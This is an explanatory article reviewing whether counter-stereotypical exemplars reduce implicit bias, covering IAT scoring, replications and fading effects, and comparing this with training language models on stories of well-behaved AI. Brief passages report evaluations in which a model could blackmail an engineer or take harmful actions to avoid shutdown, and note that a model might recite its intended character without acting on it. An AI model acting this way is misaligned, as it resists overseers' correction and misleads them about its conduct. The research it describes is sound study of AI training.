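# Do Good Examples Produce Lasting Change? Evidence from Counter-Stereotypical Exemplars and Prosocial Media, and What It Implies for Training Language Models

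## What do the terms and measures mean?

A counter-stereotypical exemplar is a person, real or fictional, who contradicts a stereotype about their group. Prosocial media are stories, programmes, songs or games that show people helping, cooperating or treating others fairly. Psychologists have tested for more than twenty years whether encountering such exemplars reduces prejudice, and media researchers have tested whether prosocial media make audiences behave better. AI developers now try something that looks similar. They train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on accounts of AI systems behaving well, hoping to shape the models' dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency, in a person or a model, to act in a certain way across situations.

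A viewer who dislikes a group might watch a programme about an admired member of it and then score as less biased on a test. A language model might be trained further on stories in which AI systems accept being shut down, and then more often pick the cooperative answer to a question about being switched off. Neither result would show what had changed, how long the change would last, or whether it would appear outside the test.

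Both cases closely resemble real experiments. In *(When) Do Counterattitudinal Exemplars Shift Implicit Racial Evaluations?*, Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known 2001 study by Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald. In what was presented as a general-knowledge quiz, participants saw photographs of admired Black Americans, such as Colin Powell, and notorious White Americans, such as the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. They then took a test of racial bias. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. They then had the models choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one that offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown.

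Many of the admired Black figures in the racial-bias study were entertainers or athletes, and Americans already tend to associate Black people with success in those fields. Such figures may contradict a dislike of Black people without contradicting a stereotype, so Kurdi and colleagues prefer the word "counterattitudinal" to "counter-stereotypical".

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An *immediate shift* is a difference that appears straight after the exposure. The racial-bias experiments could detect only this kind of shift, because everyone took the test immediately afterwards. Even a clear shift would have had two possible explanations. The exposure might have changed an attitude, or, since participants already knew a good deal about both groups, it might only have made favourable memories easier to recall for a few minutes.

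A *lasting change* is still there after a delay or, in a model, after further training. *Durability* measures how much of the change remains. An effect that doesn't last can *fade* until the person or model is back at the starting point, or it can *rebound*, meaning that the unwanted tendency returns stronger than it was at the start.

*Transfer* means that the change appears in settings unlike the one that produced it. A change does not transfer if, for example, a viewer warms to the person on screen but feels no different about a neighbour from the same group. In one version of this, which psychologists call subtyping, the viewer treats the admired person as an exception and keeps the stereotype. AI researchers call situations unlike those in training "out-of-distribution". Tice and colleagues built a check for transfer into their design. They wrote 4,174 test questions and produced training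 documents to match 2,671 of them. The remaining 1,503 had no matching documents, so a better score on those is harder to attribute to the model having read something close to the answer. A change that appears in some settings but not others is context-dependent.

*Changed behaviour* is also different from *changed answers*. Lai and Banaji (2019), in *The Psychology of Implicit Intergroup Bias and the Prospect of Change*, describe a 1933 survey in which 75% of White American students endorsed the stereotype that Black Americans were lazy. By 2001, only 12% did in a similar survey, but discrimination in hiring and housing continued.

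Models can show the same kind of gap between answers and behaviour. Choosing option A over option B in a written scenario only gives an answer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, came closer to testing behaviour by using simulated jobs in which a model at the AI company Anthropic could read email and take actions, including blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. They also warned that a model might learn to recite a description of its intended character without acting on it. Because the simulations were fictional, good conduct in them is only indirect evidence of how a model would behave in a real office.

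### The Implicit Association Test

People who want to look fair can adjust their answers on a questionnaire, so much of the research on exemplars relies on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Greenwald and two colleagues published this timed sorting task in 1998, and researchers use it to infer associations from differences in response speed. In this literature, "implicit bias" means a preference or association that researchers infer from how fast or how readily someone responds, rather than from what the person says. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend using "implicit" only for the indirect way of measuring. They advise against using it to mean "unconscious", as many readers understand it, because nobody has shown that an indirect measure picks up purely unconscious processes.

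*Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Lane, Banaji and colleagues, 2007) explains the procedure using the example of flowers and insects. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts them with two keys.

1. The participant practises sorting flowers to the left key and insects to the right, then good words to the left and bad words to the right.
2. The two tasks merge. The left key now serves for flowers and good words, the right key for insects and bad words.
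3. After more practice with good and bad on swapped sides, the pairings change. Flowers now share a key with bad words, and insects share one with good words.

Most people sort faster when flowers and good words share a key. Researchers use the difference in speed to measure how strong that association is relative to the opposite one. In the race version, faces of Black and White people replace the flowers and insects. Half the participants usually get the pairings in the reverse order, because whichever pairing comes first tends to look a little easier.

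The usual summary is the D score, which Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, introduced after comparing several scoring methods on thousands of online tests. For the race version it is:

D = (mean time when Black and good share a key − mean time when White and good share a key) ÷ standard deviation of the response times

The standard deviation measures how widely the times scatter around their average. Suppose someone averages 850 milliseconds on the first pairing and 750 on the second, with a standard deviation of 250. Then D = (850 − 750) ÷ 250 = 0.4. Lane and colleagues report a similar average, 0.37, for 732,881 race tests taken online between 2000 and 2006. A score of zero means equal speed on both pairings, and a negative score means the person was faster when Black and good shared a key.

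Researchers often call the divisor a "pooled" standard deviation, but they calculate it from all the response times in both pairings taken together. The pooled standard deviation in most statistics textbooks measures the scatter within each condition and then combines the two. The choice hardly matters in the invented example. With equal numbers of responses in each pairing, the textbook figure would be about 245 milliseconds and the result would be 0.41.

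Dividing by the scatter matters much more, because slow responders generally produce bigger gaps. Among voters with a strong preference for George W. Bush or Al Gore, the raw gap was about six times as large for the slowest 5% as for the fastest 5%. With D, the ratio fell to 1.4. The full scoring procedure also discards responses slower than ten seconds, adds a time penalty for errors, and averages two D scores, one from the practice rounds of the combined tasks and one from the main rounds.

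Critics have long questioned the test's retest reliability, the degree to which people who take it twice keep the same position relative to one another. Greenwald and colleagues report an average correlation of .50 across 58 studies, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About half the variation in single scores therefore reflects something stable, and the rest differs from one occasion to the next. They conclude that a single test cannot diagnose an individual but is adequate for comparing group averages. Averaging repeated tests improves reliability, as it does with blood pressure readings. In one data set, the average of eight tests over two years reached a reliability of .89. Critics have also disputed whether a score of zero means no preference. This matters for counting how many people are biased, but much less for finding out whether one group scores lower than another.

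People tend to score closer to zero on an IAT if they have taken one before. A researcher who tests the same viewers before and after a programme could mistake this practice effect for a fall in bias.

The other main doubt is how well IAT scores predict behaviour. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 people. With self-reported attitudes held constant, a difference of one standard deviation in IAT scores went with a difference of only .14 standard deviations in behaviour towards other groups. The figure for self-reports was no higher, at .11. An earlier review in the series *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) found a simple correlation of .274 between IAT scores and measures of behaviour, judgement and physiological reactions, which is higher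 but still modest.

The results behind these averages vary widely. Lai and Banaji describe a study of French grocery stores in which North African cashiers outperformed their White colleagues on shifts under managers with low bias scores and did worse than them under managers with high scores. So a manager's score can be related to how well employees perform. But a lower D score after a film is weak evidence that the viewer will treat anyone differently.

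### Comparing groups and pooling studies

Researchers use *random assignment* to find out whether an exposure causes a change. Chance decides who gets the exposure and who gets a neutral task, which in the racial-bias replication was answering quiz questions about flowers and insects. With enough participants, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including their earlier attitudes. Comparing the groups after a single test also avoids the practice effect.

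*Cohen's d* measures the size of the difference between two groups as the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of individuals within them. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 2001 experiment, with 33 people in the two relevant groups, found a difference of d = 0.94. In the first replication by Kurdi and colleagues, with 1,108 Americans, the average IAT score was 0.33 in the comparison group and 0.32 among those who saw the exemplars. Individual scores had a spread of about 0.44, so d was 0.02, which is practically no difference. Cohen's d compares groups of people, unlike the IAT's capital D, which compares one person's speeds on two tasks.

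A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into an average, normally giving more weight to the larger ones, and looks for reasons the results differ. Flaws in the studies can make the average wrong. *Publication bias* arises when journals print striking results more readily than null results, or when researchers don't submit their null results. The published average then overstates the true effect. Small studies contribute most to this overstatement, because in a small sample only a large apparent effect is statistically significant. Replication Index, a blog on research methods, suggests that publication bias may account for some of the unexplained variation in findings on the IAT and behaviour.

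### How developers train a language model

A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in stages so that the model gets better at some task. During *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict ordinary text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Midtraining* continues with selected documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a piece of text but does not yet reliably act as an assistant.

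*Post-training* turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. Tice and colleagues used a method related to reinforcement learning that trains on ready-made pairs of better and worse responses. Their model was small by current standards.

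| Stage | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Ordinary web text | 500 billion tokens |
| Midtraining | Longer and higher-quality documents, some multiple-choice questions | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | 2.15 million conversations |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse responses | 270,000 pairs |

The good examples are usually *synthetic documents*, which are articles, stories or reports that a language model writes for use as training text. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million of them, ranging from research papers and news items to science fiction and film plot summaries. Each document described an AI system in a situation like one of the test questions, the action it took, and why it avoided the alternative. One set showed acceptable actions and another showed harmful ones, because the researchers also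 wanted to test whether stories about badly behaved AI make models behave badly. Each set made up only about 1% of the training text for the model that received it.

Kutasov and colleagues' fictional stories portrayed an AI acting in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its Claude models should behave. The stories did not target the blackmail scenarios in the tests.

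Synthetic documents describe AI systems, much as a programme shows a viewer other people. The resemblance is suggestive but limited, because a viewer does not learn by predicting the script word by word. The example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning differ from these documents because they contain the assistant's own lines, which the model practises producing. Developers can also choose the stage of training at which to use the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) placed theirs after pretraining and before the fine-tuning meant to instil good behaviour, to test whether they would change what the model learned from that fine-tuning.

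That choice affects what "lasting" can mean. A person's attitude may drift back over an uneventful week, but a model's weights change only when someone trains it again, so the test of durability is the next round of training. Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" for the mix of acceptable and harmful behaviour that a base model brings to that round and draws on when prompted to play a particular character, such as an AI assistant. This is the closest thing in their work to a disposition, though they estimate it from choices between two written options.

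## Does seeing people who defy a stereotype reduce bias at once?

In the 1990s, most psychologists who studied implicit bias expected that a few minutes in a laboratory would not change it, even temporarily, because the responses were automatic. Dasgupta and Greenwald's 2001 experiment, the model for the replication described above, helped to overturn that view. It had more than 1,800 citations by September 2023, but the effect it reported has not held up well.

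### A large effect in a small sample

The participants were White and Asian American undergraduates at the University of Washington. Eighteen took the quiz about famous people and 15 took the one about flowers and insects. Each photograph appeared with two equally flattering or equally damning descriptions, and the student had to pick the true one. For Al Capone, the options were a Chicago gangster and the leader of an anti-government militia. The students then sorted the same people's names by race, as a reminder of each person's race. Nobody pointed out that all the Black figures were admirable and all the White ones notorious.

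When Dasgupta and Greenwald retested the students 24 hours later, the exemplar group still showed a weaker preference for White people on the IAT (d = 0.94 at first). On questionnaires, though, the two groups expressed similar feelings about Black and White people.

With groups of only 18 and 15 people, the estimate of d = 0.94 is very imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.2 to 1.7. A comparison this small also reaches statistical significance only if the observed d is about 0.7 or more, however small the true effect is.

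In *The Surprisingly Limited Malleability of Implicit Racial Evaluations* (2010), Jennifer Joy-Gaba and Brian Nosek repeated the study with large samples and found effects of d = 0.17 and d = 0.14. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person who had seen the exemplars would have the lower bias score about 75% of the time with an effect of 0.94, but only about 55% of the time with an effect of 0.17. Chance alone would give 50%. Kurdi and colleagues note that the 2010 results did not depend on whether participants were students or adult volunteers, or whether they took part in a laboratory or online.

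### A contest between 17 procedures

By then psychologists had proposed many other ways to lower IAT scores, but hardly anyone had compared them under the same conditions. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Marini and colleagues (2014) compared such methods in a contest. Research teams submitted 17 procedures, and the winner would be the one whose participants averaged closest to zero on the race IAT. Each procedure had to take most people no more than five minutes. The contest ran over four studies with 17,021 non-Black participants, and teams could revise their entries or drop out between studies.

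Eight of the 17 procedures lowered IAT scores, including four of the five based on counter-stereotypical exemplars. None consistently changed people's self-reported racial preferences.

The most effective intervention was a story told in the second person, in which a White man beats "you" and a Black man comes to the rescue. Its average effect over the four studies was d = 0.49. The first version had an effect of 0.24. The team then made the story longer and more violent, and the effect doubled to 0.48. For the third study they added the test's own pictures, with each Black person labelled "good" and each White person labelled "bad", and the effect rose to 0.75. In the last study it was 0.57.

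The exemplar was only one part of this procedure. The team also told readers that the next task was supposed to confirm the link between Black and good, and asked them to keep the story in mind during the task. The second most effective intervention, at 0.45, put participants on a dodgeball team with Black teammates against White opponents who cheated. At the end, participants resolved to think "good" for Black and "bad" for White. A similar resolution worked nearly as well without any story or exemplar. Participants who silently promised to think "good" whenever they saw a Black face scored 0.38 lower than the control group.

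Exemplars had little effect without such extras. One team wanted participants to practise the half of an IAT that pairs Black with good, using admired Black celebrities and infamous White people. Because of a programming error in the first study, participants saw these people but never did the practice, and their scores barely differed from the control group's (d = 0.10). After the team fixed the error, the effect averaged 0.40. Another team showed a film of a Black music teacher thanking the man, also Black, who had steered him away from crime as a teenager. Viewers found it morally uplifting, but the drop in their IAT scores was small enough to be due to chance (d = 0.15).

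A third team asked participants to imagine surviving an apocalypse with mostly Black allies, which had little effect (d = 0.12). The effect rose to 0.73 when the team added White enemies, then fell to 0.21 in the next study. But participants who imagined a pleasant meeting with a Black stranger and an unpleasant one with a White stranger scored the same as the control group.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because the teams often changed several things at once and the studies used different volunteers. A more basic problem is that it is unclear what the winning procedures changed. Lai and colleagues told one group to fake the test by slowing down when Black shared a key with bad and speeding up when White did. That group's scores fell by 0.39, about as much as with the better procedures, so a drop of that size can come from how people take the test, without any change in their associations.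 *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) followed up eight real procedures and a sham one, and none had any effect after a delay of hours to days.

### Seven experiments on the original quiz

After the contest, it was still unclear whether the 2001 quiz worked. Kurdi and colleagues, including Dasgupta, returned to that question in seven experiments with 6,953 Americans, registering their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. The table gives the average IAT scores. Higher scores mean a stronger preference for White people. Scores are best compared within a row, because the experiments differed in their test materials and participants.

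| Experiment | What participants saw | People | Control group | Exposed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 2001 quiz, with new instructions | 1,108 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 2 | The 2001 quiz, with the original instructions | 360 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 3 | More admired and more disliked figures | 334 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 4 | Strangers who did good or bad things | 1,055 | 0.12 | 0.12 (told about good and bad behaviour); 0.07 (told the racial pattern) |
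| 5 | Strangers' faces paired with pleasant or unpleasant drawings, a statement of the pattern, or both | 983 | 0.38 | 0.23 (pairings); 0.12 (statement); 0.07 (both) |
| 6 | The 2001 quiz, with the racial pattern pointed out | 1,585 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 7 | Famous figures with short labels and no quiz | 1,528 | 0.37 | 0.26 (told to look for a pattern); 0.19 (told the pattern) |

In Experiments 1 to 4, none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had worried that the famous people might have become less effective examples since 2001. After a survey, they dropped Tiger Woods and Bill Cosby, who had once been admired but was by then widely disliked. They also replaced the radio host Howard Stern, who had become too popular to serve as a notorious White figure, with Jeffrey Epstein. For Experiment 3, they chose the best-liked Black figures and the most hated White figures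 in the survey, and used sharper colour photographs. The effect was still only d = 0.15, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

Experiment 4 tested whether fame was the problem. Participants might have seen Colin Powell as a celebrity, a case of the subtyping described earlier, and learned nothing about Black people in general. So the researchers used strangers instead, pairing ten Black faces with good deeds, such as lending a friend camping gear, and ten White faces with bad ones, such as overcharging for vacuum cleaners. Over 80 trials, participants had to guess which of two deeds belonged to each face and learn the answers. The IAT then used new faces from the same set of photographs.

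If fame had been the obstacle, scores should now have fallen, but they didn't. This is weaker evidence against subtyping by fame than Kurdi and colleagues claim, because fewer than half the participants could report the racial pattern afterwards, and people who had not learned it had nothing to carry over to new faces. Scores did fall among those who noticed the pattern, which is better evidence that people can generalise from unknown exemplars.

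Experiment 5 showed that race IAT scores could still change. One group watched 36 pairings of Black faces with pleasant drawings and White faces with unpleasant ones. Another group only read a statement that such pairings were coming, then took the test before seeing any. The statement lowered scores by 0.26 and the pairings by 0.15. Doing both lowered them by 0.31, which was not reliably more than the statement alone. The test used the same faces as the pairings, so the experiment could not show whether the change would extend to other people.

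The last two experiments returned to famous people. In Experiment 6, participants took the 2001 quiz, but the instructions referred to admired Black people and disliked White people and asked participants to attend to race, which each description also named. The effect was significant but small (d = 0.18). Experiment 7 dropped the quiz, since choosing between two biographies may distract people from whether the person is good or bad. Instead, participants watched faces appear with labels such as "civil rights leader" or "convicted terrorist". Bias scores fell by roughly d = 0.24 when the researchers told participants to look for a relationship between types of people and types of description, and by roughly d = 0.39 when the researchers told them what the relationship was.

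### Absorbing a pattern or noticing it

Psychologists have two main accounts of how exemplars might change an IAT score. In the older account, people automatically associate things that occur together, even if they don't notice the pairing. Seeing admirable Black people should then be enough to change the score, however the experimenter describes the task. In the newer account, people draw inferences from what they notice or hear, and these inferences affect even their fast responses. An exemplar would then have little effect on someone who didn't notice its connection to the group.

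The effect of the statement in Experiment 5 is hard to explain under the older account. Participants in that group saw no pairings, yet their scores fell further than those of people who watched 36. Experiment 7 is also useful because participants were randomly chosen to hear the pattern in advance, and both exposed groups then saw the same material.

Experiment 4 looks like a counterexample. One group heard beforehand that the Black people would behave morally and the White people immorally. Their average score of 0.07 was not significantly different from the control group's 0.12, so drawing attention to the pattern was apparently not enough to reduce bias.

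Kurdi and colleagues reply that participants often didn't take in the instruction. Only 42% of exposed participants in Experiment 4 met their standard for having noticed the pattern, compared with 67% in Experiment 6 and 85% in Experiment 7. Their explanation is plausible, since participants were also trying to memorise which deed went with each of 20 strangers. But the claim is then about people who noticed the pattern, not everyone who was told about it. Those who noticed may have been more attentive or less biased to begin with, and random assignment doesn't rule that out.

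Experiment 4 may also contradict the others less than it seems to. The gap between the informed group and the control group was 0.05, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.11. Experiment 6 found a gap of 0.08, which is inside that range. The two results could easily reflect the same small effect, which only the larger study was able to detect.

Across all seven experiments, bias fell twice as much among people who could recall the pattern as among those who couldn't. The definition of awareness was fairly generous, since participants only had to remember either that the Black people were good or that the White people were bad, although in most of the experiments they also had to say they had realised this during the task. The questions came after the IAT, so some people may have worked out the pattern late. Bias also fell among people who couldn't recall the pattern, so either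 the questions missed some people who had noticed it, or a little learning happens without noticing. The results therefore support a role for attention, but they don't prove that people reasoned their way to a lower score. The researchers acknowledge that some older theories of associative learning also give attention a role.

A reviewer raised another possibility, that participants guessed what the researchers wanted and responded accordingly. Kurdi and colleagues answer that such participants would surely have changed their questionnaire answers too, since those are easier to control, but the procedures did not shift them. This argument is fair but not decisive, because participants already rated Black people above White people on the questionnaires and may have seen little need to change their answers. The faking group in the earlier contest also showed that people can deliberately lower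 an IAT score once someone explains how.

### Was the original effect ever real?

Kurdi and colleagues think the effect found in 2001 was probably real and that it shrank over time. Admirable Black figures have become more common in the American media since the 1990s. A quiz full of them may have seemed unusual to students in 2001, leading them to notice the pattern without help. Surprise generally aids learning. But nobody asked the 2001 participants what they had noticed, so this explanation can't be checked.

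They also argue that a false positive is unlikely because some of the 2010 experiments produced significant results. Replication Index's *Why you should not trust IAT researchers* (2024) objects that this argument relies on statistical significance and ignores the size of the effects, which were much closer to zero than to 0.94. The objection is right about the size. The 2010 results suggest that a small effect existed, but they don't support a large one. Pooling the first three Kurdi experiments gives roughly d = 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.12, so by the 2020s the plain quiz had almost no effect. Social change could account for some of the decline, but most of it, the fall from 0.94 to 0.17, can be explained by a chance result in a sample of 33 students.

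### Stories and gender stereotypes

Stories might do better than a quiz, since they can make the link between a person and a trait obvious. Block, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes*, tested this with 336 children aged six to eleven at a science centre in the Pacific Northwest. A researcher read each child two short stories about a boy and a girl who grow up to do what they loved as children. In the stereotypical version, the boys liked maths and went into jobs such as maths professor, while the girls liked reading and became writers. The counter-stereotypical version swapped the characters' sexes. A control version replaced maths and reading with swimming and tennis.

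The children then took a child-friendly IAT on whether they associated maths with boys and reading with girls. Average scores were 0.20 after the stereotypical stories, 0.10 after the sports stories and 0.02 after the counter-stereotypical ones. The gap between the two maths versions was d = 0.49, about the same as for the rescue story in the adult contest, but it combines the effect of hearing the stereotype with the effect of reading about girls who like maths. Compared with the sports stories, scores were lower by d = 0.21 after the counter-stereotypical stories, which was not statistically significant, and higher by d = 0.30 after the stereotypical ones, which was.

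Even those comparisons with the sports stories are weak, because the researchers tested that group a few months later and did not randomly assign children to it. The solid finding is that the two maths versions led to different scores. The stories did not change how strongly the children associated maths with themselves, which matters if the aim is to keep girls interested in the subject.

The effect of age differs between studies. Gonzalez, Steele and Baron (2016) exposed 369 children to positive Black exemplars and found less implicit racial bias afterwards among those aged about ten, but not among those aged about seven. In the maths study, the effect was clearer in the younger half of the sample. Block and colleagues suggest that young children pay more attention to gender than to race. That would fit the idea that an exemplar works only if the audience notices the exemplar's group, but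 the difference between age groups in their own study was not statistically reliable and may be due to chance.

Most of this evidence comes from the IAT. *Counter-stereotypical pictures as a strategy for overcoming spontaneous gender stereotypes* (Finnegan, Oakhill and Garnham, 2015) used a different test, in which thirty British students had to decide quickly whether two words, such as "bricklayer" and "sister", could describe the same person. They then looked at 24 pictures of people in jobs that defied gender stereotypes, including a female bricklayer and a male make-up artist, and answered four questions about each person's life. When they repeated the word task, their accuracy on pairs that defied a stereotype had risen by 9.87%. In a second experiment, with pictures of people in stereotypical jobs, it rose by 0.12%. The students clearly got better at a task that has correct answers,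 but realising that a bricklayer can be someone's sister is a modest change, and it need not alter what anyone expects of the next bricklayer they meet.

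## How long does the reduction last?

Before Lai and colleagues followed up the successful procedures from the contest, few experiments had tested whether changes in implicit associations last. A draft meta-analysis available to them covered 585 experiments that had tried to change these associations, and only 22 tested people again after the first session. Nine of the 22 found a lasting change, seven found none and six had mixed results, on subjects as different as prejudice against fat people and teenagers' social anxiety. The published version, *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019), counted samples instead of experiments and found a delayed test in 38 of 598. Only 17 samples received a treatment that took more than one session.

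### Nine procedures, a few days later

In the two studies of the 2016 follow-up, 6,321 non-Black students each went through one of the contest's eight successful procedures, the sham procedure (faking the test), or no procedure. They then took the race IAT and received an email asking them to take it again later.

Study 1 was too small to reliably detect a lasting effect. It had 1,021 participants at two universities, spread over ten groups, and 872 of them came back, on average 3.3 days later. If a procedure had kept all of its typical effect from the contest (d = 0.32), Study 1 would have had a 31% chance of detecting it at the second session. This chance of detecting a real effect is called *statistical power*. It was low partly because the researchers used a strict significance threshold (p < .01) to account for their many comparisons. Study 2 had more than five times as many participants,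 from 17 American universities. Of these, 4,888 returned, after 1.9 days on average, which gave the study 99% power to detect the same effect.

In separate tests of each procedure, five of the nine lowered scores immediately in Study 1 and eight did in Study 2. When the researchers pooled the studies, all nine lowered scores. The table shows the pooled effects as Cohen's d, where positive numbers mean less bias than in the control group.

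| Procedure | Straight after | At follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faking the test (sham) | 1.03 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 |
| Story of a Black rescuer and a White attacker | 0.52 | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| Resolving to think "good" at each Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.24 |
| Practising "Black and good" with famous exemplars | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Dodgeball with Black teammates | 0.39 | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.21 |
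| Imagined apocalypse with Black friends and White enemies | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.09 |
| Writing in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 |
| Pressing a key when a Black face appears with a good word | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.03 to 0.21 |
| Watching Black faces with good words, White faces with bad ones | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.11 to 0.13 |

None of the nine interventions met the researchers' threshold at follow-up. The resolution to think "good" came closest, but they regard that result as a probable false positive. Eight of the nine estimates were in the direction of less bias, but all nine comparisons used the same control group, so a control score that was slightly high by chance would make every intervention look more effective. The intervals rule out a large remaining effect but not a small one. The rescue story, for example, could have kept at most about a third of its original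 effect.

In Study 2, students who read the story scored only 0.05 lower on the IAT at follow-up than students who read nothing. The readers averaged 0.58 beforehand, 0.27 straight afterwards and 0.43 at follow-up. The students who read nothing went from 0.58 to 0.48 and stayed there, presumably because of the practice effect described earlier. Without this control group, about half of the readers' improvement would have seemed to last.

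The fakers' scores changed similarly, falling from 0.55 to −0.16 and then rising to 0.46. They had learned a trick for one test and didn't use it on the next. If the real procedures worked the same way, they never changed attitudes, so there was no change to fade.

People who returned early showed no more lasting benefit than people who returned late. Lai and colleagues infer that the effects disappeared within a day or so, too soon for the differences in return times to show the decline. This is hard to reconcile with the 2001 experiment, which reported a reduction after 24 hours, but that experiment compared only 33 students. The procedures did not change questionnaire answers about race, either immediately or later. They also did not change support for affirmative action, though the researchers measured this only in Study 1, with two questions.

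Lai and colleagues use "rebounded" to mean only that the scores moved back towards the control group's. The closest result to a true rebound was in Study 1, where students who had imagined the apocalypse later scored higher than the control group by d = 0.34. But they still scored slightly below their own starting level, and the difference did not appear in the larger study.

### Stable people or stable surroundings?

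In *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, Vuletich and Payne (2019) reanalysed data from 4,842 participants in Study 2 to find out what had returned to its old level. Their conclusion was almost the opposite of the obvious reading, which is that implicit bias returns after it is reduced because it is deeply rooted.

The correlation between students' scores on the first test and at follow-up was only .25, lower than it should have been if each student had a fixed attitude. The correlation for campus averages was .72, so campuses that started with more bias than others tended to end with more. (That figure is imprecise because there were only 18 campuses, by Vuletich and Payne's count, and a rough 95% interval runs from .38 to .89.) The campus averages had returned to their earlier levels, while individual students' scores had changed mostly at random.

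Keith Payne and his co-workers call their explanation the "bias of crowds". They think an IAT score reflects whichever associations come to mind easily at that moment, which depends heavily on a person's surroundings. Individual scores vary because one student has just watched the news and another has just left a seminar. Averaging over hundreds of students cancels these passing influences and leaves the effect of the surroundings they share. A story about a Black rescuer would be another passing influence. It shifts a student's score for a few minutes, and then the student goes back to the same campus, media and segregated neighbourhoods. On this view, bias persists through these stable surroundings, so anyone who wants a lasting change should work on them.

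Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, reply that an unreliable test would produce the same pattern. If bathroom scales were wrong by a random ten kilos each time, two readings for the same person would barely agree, but the average for a whole town would hardly change from one day to the next. That stable average would not show that weight is a property of towns rather than of individuals.

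A little algebra shows how easily averaging can do this. Let c be the share of the variation in single scores that comes from lasting differences between campuses, p the share from lasting differences between people on the same campus, and n the number of people per campus. The correlation between a campus's two averages should then be roughly:

(c + p/n) ÷ (c + (1 − c)/n)

For individuals, the correlation is c + p, here .25. With about 270 people per campus, a campus correlation of .72 requires c to be only about 0.006, meaning that lasting differences between campuses account for 0.6% of the variation in scores. That would put a typical campus about 0.03 IAT points above or below the average. Such a difference could come from something about the campus or from slightly more biased students enrolling there.

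The same formula explains a test that Vuletich and Payne ran on their own result. They shuffled students at random into imaginary campuses, which makes c zero, and the campus correlation dropped to the individual level, so the real campuses must differ in some way. Connor and Evers instead removed the highest scorers from high-bias campuses and the lowest scorers from low-bias ones. The campus correlation fell as they removed more people, and they concluded that the stability of campuses came entirely from stable individuals. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) reply in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* that an individual's stability may itself come from a place. A student who regularly walks past a Confederate monument might score consistently a little higher, and removing that student from the data also removes some of the monument's influence.

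Both sides now accept that people differ, that places differ and that single scores are noisy. They still dispute whether the low correlation of .25 means that people's biases really changed between the tests.

The 2016 data give some reason to doubt that individual biases are ephemeral. If bias drifted from day to day, two tests in the same session should agree better than tests two days apart. In Study 2, students took the first and second tests in one sitting, and the correlation between them was .25, the same as between the first test and the follow-up. Most students went through a procedure between the first two tests, which may have lowered that figure. But Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020) cites an earlier study in which two similar race IATs in a single session correlated at only about .2, and longitudinal work in which the reliable part of people's scores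 stayed highly stable for years. *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably* (Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai, 2023) confirms that repeated testing gives dependable individual scores. This stability doesn't refute the environmental theory, since someone who lives in the same surroundings all year would have a stable average too.

The best evidence for the theory comes from comparing places. Payne's National Academies presentation, *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, reports that implicit bias today is higher where enslaved people made up more of the population in 1860, with correlations of .37 across counties and .64 across states. Present-day poverty, segregation and blocked social mobility partly account for the link. In the campus data, too, markers of structural inequality predicted which campuses had higher average bias. In *Variability Across Time in Implicit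 Weight-Related Bias*, Ravary, Bartz and Baldwin similarly argue that some of the fluctuation in the scores of 259,613 women who took a weight IAT between 2004 and 2018 follows social and cultural changes and isn't noise. These findings are correlational, and places with different histories also differ in many other ways.

Connor and Evers also show how little a strong correlation between averages can mean. On a large public website, average IAT scores are highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and the weekday averages are very stable (r = .95). Yet the day of the week explains only about 0.01% of the variation in individual scores, compared with 6% for a person's own previous score. Payne and colleagues reply that even a tiny weekday difference would matter if it predicted discrimination across a whole country. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that an individual's attitude changes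 between Friday and Sunday.

Whoever is right, noise in the IAT can't explain why the effects of the nine procedures disappeared, because each group had about 500 people and the same test had clearly detected the effects at the first session. The theory offers an explanation, and Galvan and Payne (2024) continue to defend it in *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, but nobody in these studies changed a campus to see whether its students' scores would change too.

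### Does a lower score change what people do?

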